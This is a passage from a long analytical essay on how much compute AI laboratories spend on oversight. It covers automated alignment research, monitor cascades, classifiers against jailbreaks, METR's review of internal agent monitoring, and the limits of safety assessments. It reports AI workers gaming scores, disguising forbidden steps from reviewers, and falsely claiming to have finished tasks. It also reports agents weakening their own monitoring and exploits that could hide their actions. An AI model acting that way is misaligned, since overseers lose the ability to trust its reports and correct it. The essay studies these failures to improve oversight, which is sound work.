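| Power seeking | Does harm or acts covertly to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
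| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements held for models up to 4.7 times larger, and the Petri audits found less misbehavior in almost every comparison. The study also appeared under the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which better fits tasks that already have good benchmarks.

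On average, a run reached about 80 percent of its final score a quarter of the way through. A laboratory that stopped there and used the other three quarters of its compute for checking would have an oversight share of 75 percent but lose only about a fifth of the score.

The later gains may be worth even less than they appear. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboards for deception and prompt injection, scoring each from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5, and the winner 2.1. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference that could be chance. The audit covered only four methods from each of two leaderboards, so this is early evidence that moving from the middle of a leaderboard to the top adds little real safety.

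### Checks that were too weak, and one that mattered

The capability check detects only large losses. It disqualifies a model if the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's score lies entirely below the untrained model's interval. Each test has only 200 or 300 questions, so a model can drop by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

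Detecting a drop of 3 points instead of 12 would take about 16 times as many questions, because a confidence interval narrows with the square root of the sample size. Running the stricter test on all 1,601 methods in the study would take a lot of compute, but running it only on the ten winners would add about a tenth to the compute used for the original capability checks.

A check for needless refusals had a much larger effect in two longer runs. Twelve workers spent seven days trying to fix ten kinds of misbehavior at once in each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The easiest way for a model to look safer is to refuse more, so the evaluator rejected methods that increased refusals of harmless requests. On the smaller model, the highest raw score was 48.0, but the best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Refusals contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

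Without that check on refusals, the team would have adopted a much less helpful model and reported more than twice as much progress. The check added little work because the judge rated refusals in the same audit conversations it was already scoring for safety. The winning method only just passed, so it may have done so partly by luck.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether AI workers could improve a production model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is more promising than the April transfer attempt, but the workers trained the model directly instead of transferring a method from small models. They were also optimizing for the same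 kind of Petri audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only ten kinds of misbehavior.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least one year of experience in AI safety and averaged 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

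The people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas each AI team could make about 150 attempts and learn from every score. The AI result was also the highest of many noisy scores, so it benefited from luck even when nobody cheated. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas, or would compare those ideas with each AI worker's first proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they suggest that AI workers could find promising methods for people to refine.

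The size of the AI teams' advantage also depends on whether average or best ideas are compared. On deception, AI teams closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six human ideas closed an average of 20 percent, according to Anthropic. The best AI method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, although a few rounds of testing might have fixed some of those ideas.

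### Cheating in 2.4 percent of runs

The transcript audit found cheating in 39 of 1,601 sessions, or 2.4 percent. The categories overlap:

- In 26 sessions, the worker resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. One worker's reasoning described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it built training data to imitate the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden step so that the reviewer would approve it.

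Only one of these methods, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner.

The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the audit caught. Assuming the audit made no false accusations, the true rate was 3.0 percent if it caught 80 percent of cases, 4.9 percent if it caught half, and 24 percent if it caught one in ten. The study gives no detection rate for its audit, but one could be estimated by planting known violations in copies of the transcripts.

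Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the worker and its monitor were likely to make correlated errors. Sonnet 5, which read the transcripts first, was only partly independent because it comes from the same company. Opus reviewed only the sessions that Sonnet flagged, so it could dismiss a flag but couldn't find cheating that Sonnet had missed.

Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the audit caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. It warns that future models may not do this. Chen and colleagues add that their workers weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) cites a finding that published tests may overestimate how well monitors work, because the tests use fairly short transcripts and few kinds of cheating.

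Arcadia Impact's experience suggests that a person can easily miss this sort of behavior. In its runs, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred results. The researcher in charge of one run reported that it had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor, another had optimized directly against the hidden score, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to benefit from noise.

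Arcadia found these cases by copying a worker's conversation partway through and asking the copy what it was trying to achieve. This uses few resources, and the original can keep working without knowing about the question. Arcadia doesn't rely heavily on the copy's answers because the copy might lie.

Changing the incentive may work better than catching the cheating. In another Arcadia run, the workers reached the maximum score almost immediately. With nothing left to gain from the official test, they built harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. Arcadia considered this its most successful run by far, and a repeat produced similar results. Arcadia thinks the workers focused on the purpose of the task because they could not raise their score any further.

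### What the work and the checks cost

Chen and colleagues estimate that an AI worker costs $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The $4 isn't directly comparable with the April study's $22 because it covers only inference, the cost of running Claude itself, while the $22 also includes training the models in the experiments. The two studies also used different versions of Claude and ran different experiments. The April study doesn't split its $18,000 between inference and training, so it's unclear from these figures whether Claude's own work became cheaper.

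The August study's other details show how much experiments can change the price of an agent-hour. If all ten teams worked for the full 48 hours, they used 2,400 agent-hours. Training 1,601 models for half an hour each took about 800 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, training raises the cost of each agent-hour by $1, to $5. In the longer runs, each worker had eight GPUs, which would add $24 an hour and bring the total to $28.

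Neither study reports enough to calculate oversight's share of the cost, but rough bounds are possible. The April figures don't separate checking from research, and the August study gives no costs for its monitors, its evaluator or its audits. On the same assumptions, each August method cost about $6 in inference and $1.50 in training. If testing it took another half hour on one GPU, that would add $1.50.

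The result then depends on what the monitors cost and on whether testing counts as oversight. A researcher would have to test each method anyway to know what to try next, but the test also exposes methods that don't work. The table uses two guesses for the combined cost of the monitors and the transcript audit, $0.50 or $6 per method. The higher guess equals the cost of the worker's own inference.

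| Cost of monitors per method | Testing counts as | Overhead h | Oversight share s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 | Research | 0.06 | 5% |
| $0.50 | Oversight | 0.27 | 21% |
| $6 | Research | 0.67 | 40% |
| $6 | Oversight | 1 | 50% |

The lower guess for the monitors is probably closer. A worker searches the web, compares several ideas, writes the code and fixes its mistakes, and it has to process much of its earlier work again at each step. The monitors read a finished program and paper, and the audit covers only parts of most transcripts. The table leaves out the final Petri audits and the time people spent choosing benchmarks, when they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers for each candidate.

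If the lower guess is right, Chen and colleagues could have had a second model family repeat every monitoring step for another $0.50 per method, or about $800 for the whole study. That is less than the cost of paying one human researcher for an eight-hour day, and the second set of checks would have given some indication of how much cheating Claude's own checks had missed.

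## How much compute laboratories spend on oversight

The clearest public figures on compute used for oversight come from commercial products, where companies check users' conversations for dangerous requests. These figures range from about 1 percent to nearly 20 percent of the compute. Laboratories have disclosed less about oversight of the agents they use for their own research, and most of the public evidence concerns how much of that work the monitors can access.

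### Safety checks in products

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner model reads a written policy and judges whether content breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this reasoning took up to 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so the average share is probably lower. A 16 percent share is an overhead of 0.19 units of oversight compute per unit of other compute.

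Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are programs that read users' messages and Claude's answers, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, increased compute use by 23.7 percent, which makes oversight 19 percent of the total. The researchers estimated the increase by sampling 1,000 exchanges from Claude's website and counting how many tokens each classifier would have to process (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

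The classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, or disguised harmful requests, from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. The 2026 version refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests and uses roughly 1 percent more compute. Anthropic gives the 1 percent figure for conversations with Claude Opus 4, a large model. If a smaller model handled the same conversations, the classifiers would increase compute by a larger percentage.

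OpenAI's figure is sixteen times Anthropic's, but the two cover different work and don't measure how careful each company is. Anthropic's classifiers are designed to detect one family of dangers, while OpenAI's Safety Reasoner also checks images, videos and conversations about self-harm. Neither figure includes the compute used to train a model to behave safely.

### How a two-stage check saves compute

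Most conversations are harmless, so reading every one carefully wastes compute. A *cascade* first runs a filter that uses little compute, then sends only the suspicious cases to a reviewer that uses far more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which the first layer quickly rejected most candidates.

Let f be the cost of the filter and r the cost of the reviewer, both as fractions of the worker's compute, and let e be the share of the work that the filter flags. The overhead is

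h = f + er

If a reviewer reads all of a worker's output and uses 50 percent as much compute as the worker, adding a filter can reduce the total to 3 percent. The filter reads everything, using 1 percent as much compute as the worker, and the reviewer reads only the 4 percent that the filter flags.

A cascade can also waste compute, because every flagged case goes through both stages. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) notes that a cascade can use more compute than the large model alone if most cases are hard. In the example above, this happens only if the filter flags more than 98 percent of the work. If the filter used a third as much compute as the reviewer, the threshold would be 67 percent.

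Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead and refusals of the first classifiers had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. This gave Anthropic's researchers a commercial reason to look for savings. They built three successors and paid people to attack them. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

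| System | Compute, first version = 100 | Approximate overhead | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate checks of messages and answers | 100 | 23.7% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 36% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 6.6% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 5.1 |

The overhead column is based on the assumption that the first system in the comparison had the same 23.7 percent compute overhead as the published one. On that assumption, the last system's overhead is 0.8 percent, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 percent.

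The second system used more compute because a larger classifier read Claude's answers alongside the requests. Attackers had been getting past the earlier system with tricks such as telling Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which worked because an answer about flavorings looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the request. The third system kept this improvement but reduced compute with a cascade, in which a filter checked all traffic and a larger reviewer checked only what the filter flagged. The filter was about a third the size of the reviewer and flagged about 10 percent of traffic, so it accounted for 77 percent of the compute, and reducing the reviewer's compute would have saved very little.

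The fourth system therefore replaced the filter with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already done most of the work. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to the reviewer.

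The savings are much better established than the improvement in safety. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the first system and one in the last, but they made 695,000 attempts on the first and 198,000 on the last. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four, and the difference between four and one could be luck. Still, the large saving doesn't appear to have made the system noticeably easier to break.

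### What the filter misses

A reviewer can catch only what the filter sends it. If the filter flags 80 percent of bad actions and the reviewer recognises 90 percent of those, the two together catch 72 percent. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 80 percent, however much compute it used.

The laboratory can make the filter more sensitive, but then the reviewer has more to read. The table uses the same compute figures as before, 1 percent for the filter and 50 percent for the reviewer. The detection rates are invented.

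| Work flagged | Bad actions flagged | Bad actions caught | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60% | 54% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 80% | 72% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 6% |
| 30% | 97% | 87% | 16% |
| Everything, with no filter | 100% | 90% | 50% |

Raising the share of actions the filter flags from 4 to 10 percent catches nine more of every hundred bad actions and uses an extra 3 percent of the worker's compute. Going from 30 percent to reviewing every action without a filter catches only three more and uses an extra 34 percent. A cascade is therefore a good choice if the laboratory can tolerate some misses, but a poor one if a single miss could be a disaster.

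In a cascade, the reviewer receives only the cases the filter flags, so using a different model as the reviewer doesn't help with the cases the filter misses. Variety does help in a panel where any overseer can raise the alarm, because one overseer can catch what another misses. Cunningham and colleagues also benefited from variety in the second stage, where they averaged the scores of the probe and the classifier. The two made more independent errors than a pair of ordinary classifiers, so together they recognised more jailbreaks among the flagged cases.

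Misses are also unlikely to be random if the worker or user is trying to avoid detection. An attacker needs to fool only the low-compute stage. None of the paid attackers found a single method that got the third system in the comparison to answer all eight questions fully. Experts outside that programme did find such methods, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Rereading a random sample of what the filter passed is a slow way to find the violations it missed, just as it is when an auditor checks a human judge's work. Planting known violations takes much less compute, provided the laboratory sends them through the filter and not straight to the reviewer.

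In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for security incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the internet. The first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while preparing material for outside evaluators, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, and would have had to read 52 times as many without the scan.

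The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring because a search that detected only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time. But the company knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might not leave a web address for the first stage to detect.

Reviewers that use a lot of compute also make mistakes. In a test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), Safety Reasoner labelled 52.2 percent of examples correctly. The test was strict, because the model had to judge each example correctly under every one of several policies. With five policies, a model that was right 88 percent of the time on each would get about the same score. Even so, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reasons from the written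 policy.

### Monitors on a laboratory's own agents

Internal agents are harder to monitor than chatbots because they work for hours, can change files and settings, and sometimes have access to the systems that monitor them. In October 2026 the AI safety research group METR published a trial inspection of OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR estimated that the system could monitor 75 to 94 percent of traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

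That range measures how much traffic is monitored, not how much compute the monitors use. But coverage limits how many bad actions the monitors can catch. If a cascade catches 72 percent of the bad actions in the traffic it checks, and bad actions are equally common in the rest, it catches between 54 and 68 percent of all bad actions. An agent that knew which traffic was exempt could do more damage by acting there.

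METR also looked for ways agents could escape the monitors. It found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though METR hasn't evaluated the fixes. OpenAI also disclosed the same month that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

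More compute would not have solved these problems. If monitoring uses 3 percent as much compute as the agents it covers, extending it from 75 to 100 percent of traffic takes less than 1 percent of the agents' compute. It is harder to find every way an agent can run and make sure none bypasses the monitor.

Anthropic's monitoring has similar gaps. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action before it happens. Roughly half of the tokens from its internal agents reached a monitor at some point. A second stage removed false alarms and sent about 50 records a week to human researchers. The company acknowledged simple ways to disable the monitoring, but withheld the details from the public version to keep them out of search results and training data.

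Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an expansion of this monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier for them. It designed the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it, because if every flagged action lowered the model's reward, the model might learn to avoid flags and continue the misconduct. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments have to wait for a manual review or an updated classifier.

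An environment that stands idle for three weeks loses almost 6 percent of a year's work. Monitoring it all year at an overhead of 3 percent would have reduced output by about half as much. So even a laboratory that cares only about output may get more work done by monitoring early, if that would prevent the pause.

METR's review of the *Risk Report* raises a different concern about current spending. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a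 higher risk. Nonpublic examples made them think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggests.

The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Their reasoning affects how much to spend on oversight. If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do much harm in secret, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that current monitoring is enough. It could be far too little for a more capable model, and Anthropic has already found that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at completing covert tasks undetected.

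### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to *superalignment*, research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the superalignment team had never received that share and the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

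OpenAI's pledge would have had limited value even if the company had kept it, because it covered a fixed amount of compute, equal to 20 percent of the company's 2023 capacity, rather than a share of its later capacity. If OpenAI's capacity had grown 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world as a whole, that amount would have been about half a percent of the company's total by mid-2026. The pledge was also for research and did not cover monitoring.

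In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and the company has no veto over what they publish, as *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports. Outsiders should get a much better view of the monitoring than METR's reviewers had, but Anthropic's commitment to access doesn't guarantee any amount of compute for monitoring.

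OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, about four times the August figure. The table shows how much each oversight rate discussed so far would add to that daily amount, assuming all of it is object-level work.

| Level of oversight | Oversight share s | Overhead h | Daily cost of oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | 1% | 0.01 | $24 |
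| Cascade in the example above | 3% | 0.03 | $72 |
| Safety Reasoner at its peak | 16% | 0.19 | $457 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 19% | 0.24 | $569 |
| A continuing 20% share | 20% | 0.25 | $600 |
| Shulman's lower figure | 50% | 1 | $2,400 |
| Shulman's upper figure | 90% | 9 | $21,600 |

At the rates companies have reported for products, oversight would cost $24 to $569 a day for each researcher. Even the upper figure is less than the growth in the median researcher's AI use between August and October. If oversight took 90 percent of total spending, it would add $21,600 a day to the $2,400 spent on research. If the total stayed at $2,400, $240 would be left for research.

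### Competition and the price of a check

Competition gives companies a reason to keep overhead low. Suppose answering a batch of questions costs a company $1.00 and a rival sells the same service for $1.30. If the company matches that price, an overhead of 23.7 percent takes 79 percent of its margin, while 1 percent takes only about 3 percent. The company can't pass the extra cost on to customers if they don't notice the additional safety. With internal agents, the overhead slows research, which worries a laboratory just as much if a rival is close behind.

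The company also pays the full cost of checking but bears only part of the harm when a bad action gets through. It therefore tends to choose a target, perhaps one set by a regulator, a customer or its own safety policy, and look for the cheapest system that meets it. In the earlier table, a company that had to catch 70 percent of bad actions would flag 4 percent of the work, at an overhead of 3 percent. If a better filter could catch the same share by flagging only 1 percent of the work, the overhead would fall to 1.5 percent without making users any safer.

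When checks need less compute, however, laboratories may also do more of them. Anthropic kept the classifier that reads both sides of a conversation because the cascade reduced the compute needed to run it. On its own, the classifier would have raised the overhead by half. Similarly, Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only because most of them needed no more than a simple scan.

When the price of a check falls, total spending rises only if the laboratory runs enough additional checks to more than offset the lower price. If the price falls by 90 percent and a laboratory goes from monitoring half of its agents' work to monitoring all of it, it spends 80 percent less. To spend more than before, it would have to run over ten times as many checks. Monitoring all the work only doubles the number of checks, so the rest would have to go toward examining the same work more thoroughly.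 For example, the laboratory could have a second model family read each record, or have a reviewer approve risky actions before the agent takes them.

A government could stop companies from cutting their oversight budgets by requiring them to spend a minimum share of compute on oversight, as Shulman suggested. But companies could meet that requirement without improving safety. A company whose cascade has a 3 percent overhead could run its reviewer ten times on every flagged case, which would raise the overhead to 21 percent and the oversight share to 17 percent, but its filter would still miss the same bad actions. A rule that required companies to catch a certain fraction of planted violations would be harder to satisfy with wasted compute, though companies could still spend as little as they needed to reach that fraction.

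## Research that no objective test can grade

A laboratory can test its overseers with planted violations only if it knows what a violation looks like. In *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, experts often disagree about which results are sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that even a laboratory whose AI workers are all honest could therefore produce a large body of convincing but wrong evidence that its next model is safe. More checking of the same kind might only make the laboratory more confident in that evidence.

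### Tasks without an answer key

The paper places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task* has a standard of success that experts agree on, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks have no such standard, but some are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes it show one. The paper mainly concerns fuzzy tasks that are *hard to supervise* because people misjudge them in a consistent way.

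No objective test can grade the choice of what to measure. A laboratory can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm just to see what happens, so it has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal about the model it wants to deploy. It also has to combine the results into an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't *scheming* (pursuing a hidden aim). Someone also has to decide which lines of research deserve more effort.

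Even research that looks well defined involves judgment calls. An AI worker that searches a model for misbehavior must decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test, what an odd transcript means and what to put in the report. Anthropic's automated researchers did well on tasks with objective scores, but people had chosen the benchmarks.

Every science involves judgements like these, and scientists often get them wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually forced physicists to abandon the idea. Physics recovered because physicists kept testing their ideas with new experiments. According to the paper, alignment researchers can't count on this, because a mistaken assessment may come to light only when a dangerous model is deployed.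 That argument has less force while models are too weak to do catastrophic harm, since a laboratory can still learn from its mistakes.

### Why reviewers may miss more of an AI's errors

Human research also contains errors, so the objection depends on AI errors being harder to catch. The paper's abstract gives four reasons to expect this, the first of which is *optimisation pressure*. If a laboratory trains AI workers on reviewers' approval, the training discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

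Suppose a worker makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones, so they catch 74 and miss 26. If training eliminates the errors they caught, similar work will then contain 26 errors, and reviewers will catch about 9. Their catch rate has fallen from 74 to 35 percent, but the work has improved, because 17 errors get through instead of 26. Now suppose training corrects half of the 74 and turns the other half into subtle errors. About 50 errors then get through, almost twice as many as before training.

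The harm depends on how often training teaches a worker to disguise mistakes instead of correcting them. Training did teach disguise in an experiment that Carlsmith cites. Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid its reward hacking without removing it. A laboratory could use some of its compute to run a reviewer whose verdicts never enter training, so that workers don't learn to satisfy it. This would help only if the extra reviewer caught mistakes that the training reviewer misses.

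AI workers may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. In the paper's example, an AI researcher names a file `scheming_test.py`, and the model being tested can read the name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the wording of a test might reveal its purpose in a way that no human reviewer would check. Once someone has identified such a mistake, a large number of AI overseers can search every experiment for it. They are less useful for discovering new kinds of mistake, especially if they are copies of the worker and see nothing odd in what it did.

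People may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. A safety argument for a superhuman system might use concepts that humans don't have, or patterns that a model learned from more data than anyone could read. Debate could help if the argument broke down into steps that a person could judge, but some of those steps may have no clear right answer either. This problem is more pressing for superintelligence than for the first AIs that do research, whose work may still resemble that of human experts.

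The remaining reason is that copies share weights, data and training, so their studies tend to contain the same errors, as their votes do. According to the paper, AI workers will also produce far more research than people, which makes the connections between studies harder to trace. If a worker invents a flawed measure of safety, every later study that tries to improve the measure inherits the flaw.

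The paper cites two developers' tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already misrepresent difficult work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These cases are unusually easy to catch, because any claim to have completed an impossible task is false. The tests show a tendency to make failure look like success, but they don't measure how often reviewers would miss it in ordinary research.

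### Ten sound studies and one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if nobody finds a mistake in any of the studies behind it. The paper describes ten hypothetical studies that all suggest the next model isn't scheming but rely on the same theory of how AI behavior works. If that theory is wrong, the ten results are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Suppose the laboratory starts out thinking that there is a 20 percent chance that the model is scheming. An honest model would pass all ten studies. A scheming model has an independent 50 percent chance of passing each one if the shared theory is true. If the theory is false, which has a 10 percent chance, the studies can't detect scheming and the model passes them all. The overall chance that a scheming model passes any one study is therefore

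0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Each study reports this figure correctly. If the model passes all ten, a laboratory that treats the results as independent will calculate that a scheming model had a chance of 0.55¹⁰, or 0.25 percent, of doing so. It will then put the probability of scheming at 0.06 percent. But the theory is either true for all ten studies or false for all ten, so the correct chance of passing them is

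0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.101

The probability of scheming is then 2.5 percent, about 39 times the laboratory's estimate.

| Studies passed | Probability of scheming if studies were independent | Correct probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

An overseer that rechecked each study separately would find nothing wrong. Ten more studies of the same kind would hardly change the real risk but would make the laboratory's estimate of that risk about 400 times smaller.

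If the laboratory knows about the shared theory, it can use its compute much more effectively. Adding a study that doesn't rely on the theory, and that a scheming model would pass half the time, would halve the risk to 1.2 percent. Experiments that lowered the chance that the theory is false from 10 to 1 percent would reduce the risk to 0.3 percent.

Unnoticed assumptions are the harder problem. The paper suggests using Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but a network can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. Those dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned *gradient hacking*, or manipulating its own training, the conclusions of every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

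A laboratory could base its assessment on a few key studies instead, but it would have to trust whoever selected them. Another of the paper's ideas is to have an AI condense a large collection of research into a few new studies that people can check. A separate AI would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies, and the laboratory would use its success as the score. This would make the collection easier to review, but it could preserve a shared mistake, because the score depends on matching the original conclusions whether or not they are true.

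### Judging the worker as well as the work

In 2025, Carlsmith was more hopeful about automating alignment research, partly because people don't have to judge a result only by reading it. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can study its claims (*output-focused* evaluation) or consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the quality of the peer review (*process-focused* evaluation). Most real judgements combine the two. For example, an employer's code review might catch innocent bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones, so the employer also relies on evidence that the programmer wouldn't hide any.

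Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but with an AI they have to produce that evidence by studying the model's behavior or internal activity. For example, they could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it does well on harder ones that they can still grade. Good results would be some evidence that it also does well on problems too hard to grade. With extra compute, researchers can run a very large number of such tests, though a scheming model could behave well in all of them.

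Carlsmith also separates research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a measurement improved.
- In "normal science", experiments or mathematics can test ideas, even though people still have to interpret the results.
- In *conceptual research*, people have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future.

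Whether research counts as normal science depends on how it can be evaluated. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it qualifies because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Carlsmith puts much alignment research in the same category, and thinks its experiments are unusually good because researchers can repeat them at computer speed and look inside the models they study. People have a strong record of judging normal science, but a much weaker one of judging conceptual research.

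The essay proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. AI workers could run thousands of experiments on debate, interpretability and generalisation. In one, physicists from other fields would use AI to try to reproduce recent string theory results that the AI hadn't seen. In another, researchers would insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, recruit people who missed them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot them. AI could also forecast events that happened after its training data ended, or the future of a simulated society, which researchers could check by running the simulation.

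### Whether the plan assumes what it needs

Using AI research to learn how to trust AI research sounds circular. Carlsmith replies that people might not need much conceptual alignment research to build an AI that can do it, just as they might not need much physics to build an AI physicist. This reply works well for the experiments, because the correct answers don't come from the AI being tested. Researchers can compare the model's answer with a string theory result they kept from it, however persuasive the model is.

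Researchers can measure an evaluation method's accuracy on questions with known answers, but the result may not hold for questions without them. Suppose a method catches 95 percent of the errors in 300 test cases. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, and a hundred times as many cases would reduce it to 0.13. Even with the larger sample, researchers would not know whether the method catches 95 percent of the errors in a safety assessment or only 30 percent, because that depends on how similar the assessment is to the test cases.

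Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for the first automated researchers would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. He assumes that conceptual research will be necessary for superintelligence, but is cautiously optimistic that an AI at the level of top human experts won't require major conceptual advances first. On this view, people could do most of the necessary conceptual work themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* challenges this by arguing that people's judgement about combining evidence is unreliable. If they underestimate the risk at the start, they may trust the automated researchers too early, and those researchers will then help assess the next model.

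The plan therefore isn't circular, but it depends on a good first assessment and on evaluation methods that carry over to harder questions. Carlsmith's target makes both easier, since humans are more likely to understand research at their own level than a superintelligence's. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve evaluation, because bad judgement slows their ordinary AI research too. They may still accept an error rate that is too high for safety work, because they can rerun training after misjudging a method but may not get a chance to correct a misjudged safety case.

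### How models do on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its employees do every day. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

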